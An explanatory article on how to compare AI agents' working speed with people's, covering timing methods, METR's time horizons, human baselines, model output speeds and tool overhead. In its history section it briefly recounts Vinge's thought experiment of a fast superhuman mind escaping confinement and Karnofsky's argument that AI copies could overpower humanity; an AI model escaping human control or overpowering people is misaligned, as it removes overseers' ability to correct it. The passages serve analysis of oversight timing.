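# Measuring how fast AI agents work compared with people, singly and in parallel

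## What it can mean to say that an AI is faster than a person

Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) often argue that AI systems will act many times faster than the people and institutions that would have to respond to them. This matters for planning how to oversee such systems. A regulator who needs a month to reach a decision has a much harder problem if the system under review does a month's work in an afternoon than if it needs three weeks. The claim is usually given as a single number, such as ten or a hundred times faster, but that number can refer to at least four quantities: how long an AI takes to do one task, how many tasks a large group of AIs finishes in a day, what the work costs, and what share of it is good enough to use. A system can be far ahead of people on one of these and behind them on another.

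A prominent recent version of this claim appears in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. Amodei asks the reader to imagine a "country" of 50 million AI geniuses in a data centre. He writes that AI systems can operate "hundreds of times faster than humans", and in the same sentence puts the country's advantage at ten cognitive actions for every human one. Elsewhere he gives a figure of 10 to 100 times human speed for each of millions of copies, but notes that the physical world or other software may respond too slowly for them to sustain it. These figures may be compatible. The hundreds might describe how fast a model writes, and the ten its overall speed once waiting time is included. That is a guess, though, and anyone planning around the figure needs to know which quantity it measures.

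The other half of the comparison is the speed of institutions. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) considers how governments should prepare for AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive abilities. It warns that even well-designed regulation may fail to keep pace, and that good international norms and policies typically take "years or decades" to develop and implement. Those years include meetings, elections and long waits. The AI figure often covers only the time a single mind spends thinking, so the ratio of the two is very large and hard to interpret.

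### Models, tokens and agents

Most of these systems are built around a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. It reads and writes in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word, and normally writes them one after another. Its output speed is the number of tokens it writes per second for one user or agent.

An AI's output speed is easy to compare roughly with a person's. Jacob Steinhardt (2023), in *What will GPT-2030 look like?*, took 380 words per minute, or about eight tokens per second, as the rate of human thought. In April 2023 he measured OpenAI's GPT-4 at 370 words per minute and the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo at 1,200. By this measure, GPT-4 was about as fast as a person and GPT-3.5-turbo was about three times as fast. Those models are long out of date, but words per minute is still a poor measure of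 how quickly work gets done. A model may write three thousand words of reasoning about a question that a specialist answers from memory, or produce in one go a program that a person would build up over twenty drafts.

An agent is a model that works in a loop. It writes an instruction, for example to open a file or run a test. A surrounding program, called a scaffold, carries out the instruction and adds the result to the text the model reads. The model then writes its next instruction, and so on until the task is finished or the agent reaches a limit. The time an agent takes therefore depends on how fast the model writes, how many times the loop repeats, and how long the instructions take to carry out.

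The research organisation METR gives people and agents the same software tasks. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically "several times faster than humans on tasks they complete successfully". This comparison leaves out every failed attempt. Much of the gain comes from taking fewer actions, because agents often write code in one attempt where a person would revise it repeatedly, and they need to look up less. METR does not publish exact times, because they vary greatly with the company running the model and with the setup of the agent. A measured speed therefore applies only to a model in a given setup on a given kind of task.

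### Timing one task

Suppose a programmer receives a bug report at nine in the morning, works on it for a total of one hour, spends the rest of the day waiting for a colleague to answer a question, and sends off the fix at five. The wall-clock time, which runs from the start of the task to its end and includes waiting, is eight hours. The hands-on time, the part of that time when someone is working on the task, is one hour. Now suppose an agent gets the same report, finds the answer to the question in the code, and fixes the bug in six minutes.

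The agent was 80 times faster than the programmer by wall-clock time, and 10 times faster when only the programmer's hands-on time is counted. Both ratios are correct, but the 80 mostly reflects the time the programmer spent waiting for a colleague to answer email.

The raw speed ratio is human time divided by agent time on the same task, before counting failures and checking. The net speed ratio is human time divided by all the time needed to get an acceptable result with agents, including failed attempts, retries and checking. Suppose a programmer takes an hour to make a repair and an agent takes six minutes, but half of the agent's repairs are wrong and a person needs twelve minutes to check each one. Each attempt then takes 18 minutes, and a good repair takes two attempts on average, for a total of 36 minutes, two thirds of it spent on checking. The raw ratio is 10, but the net ratio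 is about 1.7.

### Many agents at once

Throughput is the work that all agents together finish per unit of time, however long each task takes. It depends as much on concurrency, the number of agents running at once, as on speed. Suppose each job takes a person an hour. One agent that finishes a job in six minutes and ten agents that each take an hour both complete ten jobs an hour, but only the single agent finishes any one job faster than the person.

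| | One agent, six minutes per job | Ten agents, one hour per job |
|---|---|---|
| Raw speed ratio | 10 | 1 |
| Throughput | 10 jobs an hour | 10 jobs an hour |
| Wait for one urgent job | 6 minutes | 1 hour |
| Ten jobs, each needing the result of the one before | 1 hour | 10 hours |
| Agent running time for 80 jobs | 8 hours | 80 hours |

One fast agent and ten slow agents can complete the same number of jobs per hour, but a customer with an emergency gets a result sooner from the fast agent. The difference grows when each job depends on the one before it, because only one of the slow agents can work at a time. The longest chain of steps that must follow one another is called the critical path of a job, and adding agents does not shorten it.

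The last row of the table shows why running time is a poor measure of output. An agent-workday is eight hours of agent running time, whatever it produces. The fast agent uses one agent-workday for the 80 jobs and the slow team uses ten, so a company that reports ten thousand agent-workdays has disclosed how long its agents ran but not how much work they did.

METR makes a similar distinction when it defines a task. It counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, because many people or many copies of a model could divide them up. The same rule applies to METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, with length measured by how long the task takes skilled people. The time horizon therefore measures difficulty, not how long the model runs.

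A company can have high throughput without high speed. *Are corporations superintelligent?* points out that a coffee chain can serve customers in thousands of shops at once, and a phone maker can split a handset's design among many teams, but no number of employees could write an operating system in a minute or play brilliant chess at one second per move.

Unlike an employer, an operator of AI can to some extent convert throughput into speed. Steinhardt describes spreading a model's computation over more chips, which makes a single copy *k*² times faster but cuts total throughput by a factor of *k*. With *k* = 5, hardware that ran 125 copies at ordinary speed would run one copy 25 times faster. He forecast that a model in 2030 would process words at five times the human rate, with a range of 0.5 to 20, and that this conversion could raise the figure to 125 times. The model would then do a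 day of continuous human thought in under twelve minutes. However, the same hardware would do only a fifth as much work in total, so an operator could not get the high speed and the high throughput at once, and each unit of computation would cost five times as much. The scheme is theoretical at large values of *k*, though Steinhardt thought a speedup of at least 100 times was likely to be feasible.

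### Where the claim comes from

The early statements of the speed claim were thought experiments. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge asked whether people could keep a superhuman machine safely confined. He told readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly, and argued that the prisoner would surely find a way out over some years of the prisoner's own time. At that ratio, a year inside the house lasts about half a minute outside it.

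Vinge called such a fast thinker "weak superhumanity", and he doubted that speed was the most important thing about a superhuman mind. He suggested that a dog's mind running very fast would remain a dog's mind, even after "a thousand years of doggy living". A more general objection is that a machine that runs ten times as fast as another can do only what the slower one could do in ten times as long. This is a fair reply to anyone who infers great intelligence from great speed, but it is a much weaker reply to worries about response times, because the slower party does not get ten times as long to respond.

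The usual name for this idea, speed superintelligence, comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). His simplest example is a whole brain emulation, a hypothetical working copy of a human brain in software (quoted at length in Milan, *On the potential of superfast minds*, 2024). Running at 10,000 times the speed of a biological brain, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. To a mind at 10,000 times human speed, a dropped teacup would seem to take hours to reach the carpet. The cup would still fall at its normal speed, so the mind would have to wait as long as anyone else to learn whether it broke.

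An emulation would take the same mental steps as the person it copies, only sooner, so one multiplier covers everything it does apart from waiting. A language model takes different steps and has different strengths and weaknesses. Steinhardt therefore advises against picturing a "sped-up human" and prefers "sped-up worker", with an unfamiliar profile of skills. The multiplier for such a worker has to be measured task by task. Vinge's million and Bostrom's ten thousand were assumptions chosen to show what would follow, not measurements.

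Bostrom distinguished speed superintelligence from collective superintelligence, which comes from many smaller intellects working together. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to his book, illustrates the difference with the task of finding a fact on the internet. A person working at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side would find it only a bit sooner than one. The guide adds that groups have more communication overhead. Groups do much better on work that divides easily.

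In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022), Holden Karnofsky argued that AI could overpower humanity without being smarter than people, because the computing power used to train the first human-level system could also run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each. This argument is about throughput and resources. It does not require any copy to think faster than a person, so it is not evidence that AI will respond to events in seconds.

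*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) separates the number of agents, the time per task and the computing budget more clearly than most. It defines a "superhuman coder" as a system of which an AI company could run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers, using 5% of its computing budget, with each agent finishing coding tasks in a thirtieth of the time that the company's best engineer needs. The agents need not write or "think" 30 times faster. Multiplying their number by their speed on tasks gives the coding throughput of at least 900 engineering departments. This definition too describes a future system. For the agents of early 2025, the paper's analysis of METR's data gave an average speed advantage of roughly five times.

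### The order of the measurement

The first step is to measure the person's time, because it is the numerator of every speed ratio and the choice between wall-clock and hands-on time can change the result by a factor of eight, as it did with the bug report. The next step is to time the agent on the same task, by a stated clock. Dividing the person's time by the agent's gives the raw ratio, and accounting for failures, retries and checking gives the net ratio. This adjustment has to come before multiplying by the number of agents, since a thousand agents with a high failure rate mostly create checking work for people.

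Speed can also be measured for several agents working at once. It then depends on how many agents run, how far the job can be divided among them, and how long its critical path is. A fair comparison gives both sides the same budget, because the money spent on agents could have hired more people.

An organisation's speed is not the speed of its members. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from Target, the American chain of shops. An employee can try to stop the thief on the spot, as quickly as any individual could, because the company worked out its procedures beforehand, perhaps over months or years. If nobody at Target had thought about that kind of theft, the time to compare with an agent's six minutes would have been the months needed to work out a procedure.

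## Timing the human worker

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) reports, as a side check on its main results, that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own code as the maintainers who work on it day to day. A gap that large can determine whether an agent counts as faster than a person. If an agent fixes a bug ten times faster than a contractor, it is twice as fast as a maintainer at the low end of the range but takes nearly twice as long as one at the high end.

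### Whom to time, and with what tools

David Rein, a co-author of that paper, explained how METR chooses the people it times in an interview on the podcast AXRP, *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. METR looks for people one would expect to do this kind of work, with a reasonable amount of expertise in the field. Times from people picked at random off the street would be uninteresting, he said, because those people do not do this work.

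The host, Daniel Filan, objected that this hides part of the difficulty. Most people can multiply two two-digit numbers by hand in a couple of minutes. Someone who knows how can solve a simple differential equation in about the same time, though that seems much harder. Rein replied that METR wants to leave expertise out. Models already answer science questions that few people can, yet they still fail at longer jobs that need no special learning, so he would like the measure to track something closer to the number of actions a task requires. This seems right for a speed comparison, since an employer would give the job to someone able to do it, but it leaves out the time an organisation spends finding that person.

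The human time also depends on whether the worker uses AI. *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) used 220 professional tasks from 44 occupations, each with two recorded human times, one for an expert working without AI and one for an expert using it. The experts with AI took about 23% less time on average, so an agent with a raw speed ratio of 10 against the unaided experts would have a ratio of 7.7 against the aided ones. The aided experts' work was also harder to match on quality. GLM 5.2, a model from Z.ai, equalled or beat it only about half as often as it did the unaided experts' work. The unaided time is the cleaner baseline because it doesn't depend on which AI the expert used, though the aided time is closer to how many professionals now work.

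### How METR times its contractors

METR starts with self-contained tasks that a program can score. The original suite had 170. One of the shortest, identifying which of four files is a shell script, takes a person three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and writing a script to convert data between formats takes 56 minutes. One of the long tasks, speeding up a program for testing financial trades by rewriting parts of it for a graphics chip, takes eight hours.

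METR then hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. METR asks them to finish as quickly as possible and pays extra for speed or success. Typically about four people attempt each task. METR uses the scoring program to identify the successful attempts, and takes the geometric mean of their times as the length of the task. For the original study, Kwa and colleagues collected more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours.

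The geometric mean of three numbers is the cube root of their product. If three people finish in one, three and nine hours, the ordinary average is 4.3 hours and the geometric mean is 3. Rein uses it because some people take many times longer than others, and METR does not want one slow person to dominate the result.

For seven research-engineering tasks in the suite, METR instead fixed the time at eight hours and measured the quality of the result. An agent succeeds if it reaches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. This design avoids having to decide when an open-ended job is finished, but it gives no separate human time for each task.

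METR thinks its times probably overstate how long an expert would need in an ordinary job. A professional at work remembers earlier conversations, knows the code and has a good idea where the problem is likely to be, while a contractor has to learn all this during the task. METR therefore recommends reading a "two-hour task" as two hours for a new hire or a freelancer. Agents also start without that background, so contractors are a fair comparison. On the repairs to METR's own code, agents succeeded about as often as expected from the contractors' times, and less often than expected from the maintainers' times. But a manager deciding whether to give an agent a maintainer's job needs to know how long the maintainer would take.

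### What happens to the failures

People often fail at the longer tasks. In the original study, 51% of attempts at them succeeded (286 of 558), compared with 95% of attempts at the very short tasks (236 of 249). METR's human times include only the successful attempts.

A speed ratio that counts an agent's failures but ignores people's is biased against the agent. Suppose four programmers attempt a task. Two succeed, one in two hours and one in 4.5, and the other two give up after six hours each. The geometric mean of the successful times is three hours, but the four programmers worked 18.5 hours in total, or 9.25 hours per success. An employer who couldn't tell in advance which programmers would succeed would pay for about 9.25 hours of work per success.

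Rein agreed that a failure by a competent person is evidence that a task is hard. One way to use this evidence is survival analysis, a method from medical statistics, which would treat the finishing time of someone who gave up after six hours as unknown but longer than six hours. Rein thought METR would need more attempts per task to do this well. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) has since reanalysed METR's data with the failed attempts included and found that this raises models' time horizons by 28–47%.

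Some of these failures may reflect the contractors' motivation more than their ability. According to *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, METR has played down its human success rates because participants had weak incentives to finish long tasks. An employee whose job depended on a task might have kept working on it after six hours, even if a fixed-term contractor gave up.

Leaving out failures makes the human times too short, while the contractors' lack of background makes them too long as estimates for insiders. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel. People also vary in speed, so a handful of attempts gives only a rough estimate of the typical time. ErnestScribbler found that METR's time horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 if all the human times were wrong in the same direction by the typical difference between people. With an error that large in the human time,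 a raw speed ratio of 10 could really be anywhere from 4.3 to 23.

### The time horizon

METR uses these human times to place each model on a scale of difficulty. It runs an agent several times on every task, records how often it succeeds, and fits a curve to the results. In a slightly rearranged form, the curve is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the human time for the task, and *β* sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The remaining number, *h*, is the 50% time horizon: when *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half. Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% horizons were about five times shorter than their 50% horizons, which corresponds to a *β* of about 0.86. With that value, a model succeeds about 36% of the time on tasks twice as long as its horizon and about 65% of the time on tasks half as long.

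The 50% is an average over tasks that differ greatly. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The equation does not include the agent's running time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, and say explicitly that they ignore how long the AIs take. A model with a two-hour horizon might finish a two-hour task in 20 minutes, or run all day on something simple and repetitive. If its developer doubled its output speed and changed nothing else, it would finish tasks sooner but its horizon would stay the same. Growth in the horizon is therefore not evidence that agents are getting faster.

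Human time is an uneven scale even for measuring difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people two to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AIs. Raising an AI's time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report METR's newest values in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published in November 2026. They found horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of early 2025, had a horizon of about an hour on METR's previous suite. They also report a doubling time of about 3.6 months, down from the 207 days (about seven months) that Kwa and colleagues found for 2019 to early 2025.

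The human times for the long tasks on this scale are less reliable than those for the short ones. *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR's enlarged suite of January 2026, more than doubled the number of tasks of eight hours or more, from 14 to 31, but only five of these have measured human times and the other 26 have estimates. The same seems true of the November tasks, whose human times are also mostly estimates according to Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. One likely reason is cost, since having two people each attempt fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work, more than METR's entire original study took, and about half of those attempts might fail.

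In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, published in March 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide mostly because the model solved nearly everything in the suite. But Cotra also noted that long tasks more often have "guesstimated" human times, and did not take the 12 hours literally.

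These problems affect the doubling time much less. An error that makes every human time too long by the same factor raises every model's horizon by that factor and doesn't change the growth rate. ErnestScribbler's doubling times moved by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis. At the current pace, an error of a factor of 2.3 misplaces a model on the trend by about four months, but it makes a speed ratio wrong by the full factor of 2.3.

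### Estimates in place of a stopwatch

When nobody has timed the work, the usual substitutes are an expert's estimate, the workers' own recollection, or the judgment of a language model.

For 29% of the 228 tasks in the January suite, METR used an expert's estimate of how long a person would take, either because it had no human attempts or because too few of them had succeeded. Some of its other figures come from people who were only testing whether a task worked properly. While preparing the suite, METR also changed the human time estimates for 26 existing tasks, and in half of those cases it changed the task as well.

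Errors in human task times can distort a trend if they vary with task length, whereas an error by a constant factor does limited harm. Kwa and colleagues may have found a case of the first kind in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real repairs to open-source software. Its human times are estimates of how long someone familiar with the code would need. Horizons computed from those estimates doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models of the same period. Kwa and colleagues suggest this is because the estimates fall further below a contractor's time on the easy repairs than on the hard ones. Measured times can have a similar problem. If METR's stronger contractors tended to attempt the harder tasks, the measured times for those tasks would be too short. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

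Workers' own reports are easy to collect, even long after the work is finished. But Filan pointed out in the interview with Rein that when METR asked open-source developers to estimate how much AI was helping them, they were bad at it. Recalled times also blur the difference between hours worked and total time elapsed. "It took me two days" can mean sixteen hours of work, or three hours of work and a long wait for someone else.

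Zeinali and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, to judge quality. It compared an agent's work with an expert's, without being told which was which, and chose the better one or declared a tie. If the agent won or tied, it was credited with the expert's recorded time minus its own running time. If it lost, it got no credit. So if the expert took six hours and the agent 15 minutes, one wrong verdict adds or removes 5.75 hours of supposed savings. The judge agreed with human experts in 23 of 32 comparisons, or 72%. With so few comparisons, the true rate could plausibly be from about 55% to 84%. This check also tested only whether the model could pick the better piece of work. Using a model to estimate how many hours a job would take a person requires a separate test, against jobs that somebody has timed.

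The same study shows what an expert's time should include. For an unaided expert, it includes setting up the task, reading the source files, doing the work and checking it. For an expert with AI, it includes setup, writing prompts, waiting for output, monitoring, reviewing and correcting. The agent's time likewise includes every use of a tool and runs until the agent stops. Leaving out a stage on one side only can change the ratio a good deal. Suppose an accountant spends half an hour setting up, an hour reading, two hours building a spreadsheet and half an hour checking it, and an agent does the whole job in 20 minutes. The ratio is 12. Timing only the building of the spreadsheet would give a ratio of 6, because it would compare part of the accountant's job with all of the agent's.

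### Working hours and calendar hours

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) counted only hands-on time. Participants had eight hours of "active human time" to make a program for training a model run faster, with the help of one of two AI models. Those using the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8. This ratio compares human effort and does not measure how much sooner the faster program was ready.

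The difference between effort and delay grows with the length of the job, because people stop working at night and on weekends. A week of full-time work takes 40 hours of hands-on time and 168 hours on the calendar, 4.2 times as many. This factor doesn't depend on how fast anyone works. It applies in full only to long jobs, since a short one can be finished within a single working day. The table assumes a person who starts at nine on a Monday and works eight hours a day, five days a week, without holidays. It also assumes an agent that is ten times faster than the person by hands-on time and runs without a break.

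| Human hands-on time | Human time from start to finish | Start-to-finish time divided by hands-on time | Agent's advantage by wall-clock time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 8 hours | 1.0 | 10 |
| 27 hours | 75 hours | 2.8 | 28 |
| 40 hours | 104 hours | 2.6 | 26 |
| 167 hours (a working month) | 679 hours | 4.1 | 41 |
| 2,000 hours (50 working weeks) | 8,336 hours | 4.2 | 42 |

The agent is equally fast in every row. Someone waiting for the result can fairly use the last column, since an agent that works through the weekend delivers earlier. But a claim that agents "work 42 times faster" is wrong if a factor of 4.2 comes from the person's evenings and weekends. If the human time already includes nights and weekends, multiplying it by 4.2 would count them twice. METR measures its horizons in hands-on hours, and Kwa and colleagues count a month as 167 of them. So the 27-hour horizon means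 work that would keep a person busy from Monday morning until about noon on Thursday.

For very long jobs, one person's working hours become a doubtful measure. METR (2026) noted that its tasks are self-contained, whereas most work that takes people months requires collaboration. Cotra adds that a month-long software project divides quite naturally among several people, unlike the debugging of a single failing test. A colleague of Cotra's proposes measuring the difficulty of such projects by the calendar time a large team would need. That would also suit comparisons with institutions, which work in teams and on a calendar, but human performance would be harder to measure because someone would have to time whole teams.

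### Reading and typing

There are good measurements of how fast people read and type. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) combined 190 studies and found an average of 238 words per minute for adults silently reading English non-fiction. In *Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes* (Dhakal, Feit and colleagues, 2018), 168,000 volunteers copied sentences in an online test and averaged 52 words per minute. At three quarters of a word per token, these speeds are equivalent to about 5.3 tokens per second for reading and 1.2 for typing.

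These rates give a rough minimum for work that consists of reading or typing text. A lawyer who reads every word of a 10,000-word contract needs about 42 minutes at the average rate, and a typist needs more than three hours to copy it. The lawyer can finish sooner by skimming, but may miss a clause.

Typing speed is a poor guide to how long it takes to work out what to write. If the solution to METR's eight-hour graphics-chip task came to 1,000 words of code, typing it would take about 19 minutes, or 4% of the time. The worker would spend the rest reading, testing and thinking. A machine that typed instantly but was no faster at anything else would finish the task in seven hours and 41 minutes.

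## Where one agent's time goes

A language model does much of its thinking by writing, so writing takes up a far larger share of an agent's time than typing takes of a programmer's. The rest goes on reading, running tools, and waiting for servers or people. An agent works in turns, each made up of one response from the model and the tool use that follows it. Its wall-clock time is the sum over all the turns:

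*T* = Σ (*r* + *n*/*s* + *u* + *w*)

For each turn, *r* is the time the model takes to read new input, *n* is the number of tokens it writes, *s* is its output speed, *u* is the time its tools take to run, and *w* is the time it spends waiting. Waiting includes time lost to network delays, provider queues, human approvals, and rate limits, which cap how much a customer may use in a given period.

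Suppose an agent takes 60 turns to fix a bug. It writes 30,000 tokens in total, at 60 tokens per second. Each turn also includes a five-second tool call and a two-second wait, and the reading time is negligible. The table shows how long the run takes and what happens if only the output speed changes.

| | 60 tokens per second | 180 tokens per second | 1,000 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 500 s | 167 s | 30 s |
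| Tools | 300 s | 300 s | 300 s |
| Waiting | 120 s | 120 s | 120 s |
| Total | 920 s (about 15 minutes) | 587 s (about 10 minutes) | 450 s (7.5 minutes) |

Tripling the output speed cuts the total time by only 36%, because the 420 seconds of tool use and waiting stay the same. At 1,000 tokens per second, almost 17 times the original speed, the agent takes about half the original time, and no further increase in output speed could bring the total below 420 seconds.

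The 30,000 tokens are realistic for a current model. The times and speeds in *GPT-6 Astra*, a page from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, imply that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra outputs about 26,500 tokens per task at its second-highest effort setting.

### Reading in parallel, writing in sequence

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, often hundreds of billions of them. To process a token, the chips have to fetch weights from memory and do arithmetic with them. When a model reads, all the text is already there, so the chips can fetch a weight once and use it on thousands of tokens in parallel. The speed of the arithmetic therefore limits how fast the model reads. When it writes, each token depends on the one before, so every token needs a new pass through the model. Each pass also has to fetch the key-value cache, which holds intermediate results for all the text so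 far and saves the model from reading it again. The arithmetic for a single token is quick, so the chips spend most of a pass waiting for data, and the speed of the memory limits how fast the model writes.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?*, published in May 2026, estimates how fast Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights, runs on a rack of 72 Nvidia chips. The weights take up 500 gigabytes and the rack's memory can deliver 576 terabytes per second, so fetching them once takes about 0.87 milliseconds. All the users on the rack share that fetch. By the article's formulas, if 400 users each send 8,000 tokens and get 1,000 back, reading takes about 0.4 seconds and writing about 1.07 seconds. Writing therefore takes about 21 times as long per token as reading.

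Real systems are slower than this. Epoch AI fitted the formulas to test results and estimates that the chips reach about 30% of their stated memory speed and lose another five milliseconds at every step. That delay alone would limit each user to 200 tokens per second if each step produced only one token.

Agents read far more than they write. In *AgentX*, Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) replayed recorded sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to test how well different chips serve agents. In the runs with one large open model, the median request was 88,000 tokens long and the median response was 413 tokens.

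The model still spends little of its time reading, because nearly all of each request repeats the one before, so the server can reuse its cache. In *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code with two open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6, on five sets of tasks. Between 84.6% and 99.5% of the input came from the cache, and writing took at least 91% of the model's time in every case.

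The saving depends on how the agent software arranges its text. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured the share of input that came from the cache in ten agent applications. It was as high as 99% for Claude Code, which only adds to the end of its context, but 1% or less in applications that reorder or replace their context at every turn. In one test that Quilici and colleagues describe, recomputing the results for 32,000 tokens took about 2.5 seconds, while reloading them from a cache in the server's ordinary memory took 0.32 seconds.

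### Drafting with a small model

Speculative decoding can produce more than one token from each pass through the large model. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all at once, which is possible because the tokens already exist, as they do when it reads a prompt. The large model accepts the draft up to the first token it would have written differently, and replaces that token with its own. If the draft has four tokens and the first three are right, one pass produces four tokens instead of one.

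The technique works because writing leaves much of the chips' arithmetic capacity idle, so checking several tokens takes hardly longer than producing one. Epoch AI estimates that good implementations triple the rate of writing for a fixed number of users. Over a whole request, throughput increases by a factor of 1.6 to 2, since drafting does not speed up reading. The benefit disappears once a server has enough users to occupy all its arithmetic capacity.

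Most large providers probably use speculative decoding already. If so, their published output speeds include the gain, and multiplying those speeds by three to forecast the technique's effect would count the gain twice.

### How fast current models write

Several flagship models of 2026 write at roughly 45 to 62 tokens per second. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, writes at 62.2 tokens per second (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.1*), and Claude Opus 5 writes at 52.8 (*Claude Debuts Another Opus*). Artificial Analysis measured GPT-6 Astra, also released in September, at 45 to 49 tokens per second after OpenAI had released its successor.

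These speeds are roughly 40 to 50 times human typing speed. Flagship models have become much more capable since GPT-5 came out in August 2025, but they write no faster. Yu and Nathan (2026), in *Speeding up agentic workflows with WebSockets in the Responses API*, put GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 at about 65 tokens per second.

Customers can also buy faster service. Claude Opus 5's fast mode runs at about 2.5 times the standard speed, or around 130 tokens per second. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) uses speed targets of 20, 60 and 180 tokens per second for the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro, based on the service tiers on the market. Higher speed costs more to provide because the same chips can serve fewer agents at once.

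Specialised chips are faster still. OpenAI runs GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a coding model built for speed, on chips from the company Cerebras, which hold data in memory on the chip and so avoid much of the delay in fetching it. According to Yu and Nathan, who work at OpenAI, the model reached 1,000 tokens per second, with bursts of up to 4,000. These figures do not apply to OpenAI's flagship models.

The number of tokens a model writes varies much more than its output speed. Many models have an effort setting that controls how much they reason before answering. The table shows minutes per task at each setting for three models in Artificial Analysis's standard set of tests, with scores in brackets. The Claude figures come from Artificial Analysis's *Anthropic*.

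| Effort | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3.1 (43) | 3.1 (35) | 5.5 (54) |
| Medium | 6.6 (52) | 7.0 (48) | 6.5 (56) |
| High | 8.0 (55) | 9.4 (52) | 15.1 (62) |
| Extra high | 9.4 (55) | 16.2 (57) | 24.4 (62) |
| Maximum | 19.2 (57) | 25.2 (59) | 41.8 (65) |

GPT-6 Astra takes six times as long at maximum effort as at low effort, although its output speed drops only from 49 to 45 tokens per second. A smaller model can also take longer than a larger one to reach a similar score. Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's small model, takes 14.8 minutes at maximum effort to score 36, while the larger Opus 5.5 scores 35 in 3.1 minutes at low effort.

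Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* defines time per task as the number of output tokens divided by output speed, so this measure excludes the time an agent's tools take to run.

### Time spent in tools

Tools take anywhere from almost none to nearly all of an agent's time, depending on the work. In experiments by Yuan and colleagues, tools took 2–29% of the time and the model took the rest. The tool share was lowest on data-analysis questions and highest on general-assistant tasks, where the agents spent much of their time fetching web pages.

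How an agent's time is divided also depends on its software. In *AgentLens*, Hong (2026) gave the same 11 coding tasks to ten agent programs, all using a model from DeepSeek over the internet. Waiting for the model took between 47% and 78% of the time, depending on the program, and running tools took between 22% and 43%. Part of the reason is that the programs carry out similar instructions in very different ways. MetaGPT started 117 computer processes per tool call, while CAMEL started three.

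Chang and colleagues covered a wider range of work and found that tools and other software around the model took at least as much time as the model in five of their ten applications. For an agent operating a desktop computer by mouse and keyboard, the simulated desktop took over 70% of the time. For an agent doing machine-learning research, running the experiments took 90%.

The share of a run's time spent outside the model limits how much a faster model can speed up the run. If that share is *f*, even an instant model can make the run at most 1/*f* times as fast.

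| Work | Share of time outside the model | Most that a faster model could speed up the run |
|---|---|---|
| Data-analysis questions (Yuan and colleagues) | 2–4% | 25–50 times |
| General-assistant tasks (Yuan and colleagues, highest case) | 29% | 3.5 times |
| Coding with ten agent programs (Hong) | 22–53% | 1.9–4.5 times |
| Operating a desktop (Chang and colleagues) | over 70% | 1.4 times |
| Machine-learning research (Chang and colleagues) | 90% | 1.1 times |

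The rows are not strictly comparable, because each study used its own models and servers. A slower model reduces the tools' share of the total time. If the models in the general-assistant tasks had been three times faster, the tools' share would have risen from 29% to about 55%. Yuan and colleagues also count as a tool any subagent, which is a second agent that the first one starts to handle part of the job. Subagents spend time running a model too, and calls to them lasted between five and 15 minutes on average in the general-assistant tasks, so part of the 29% is model time.

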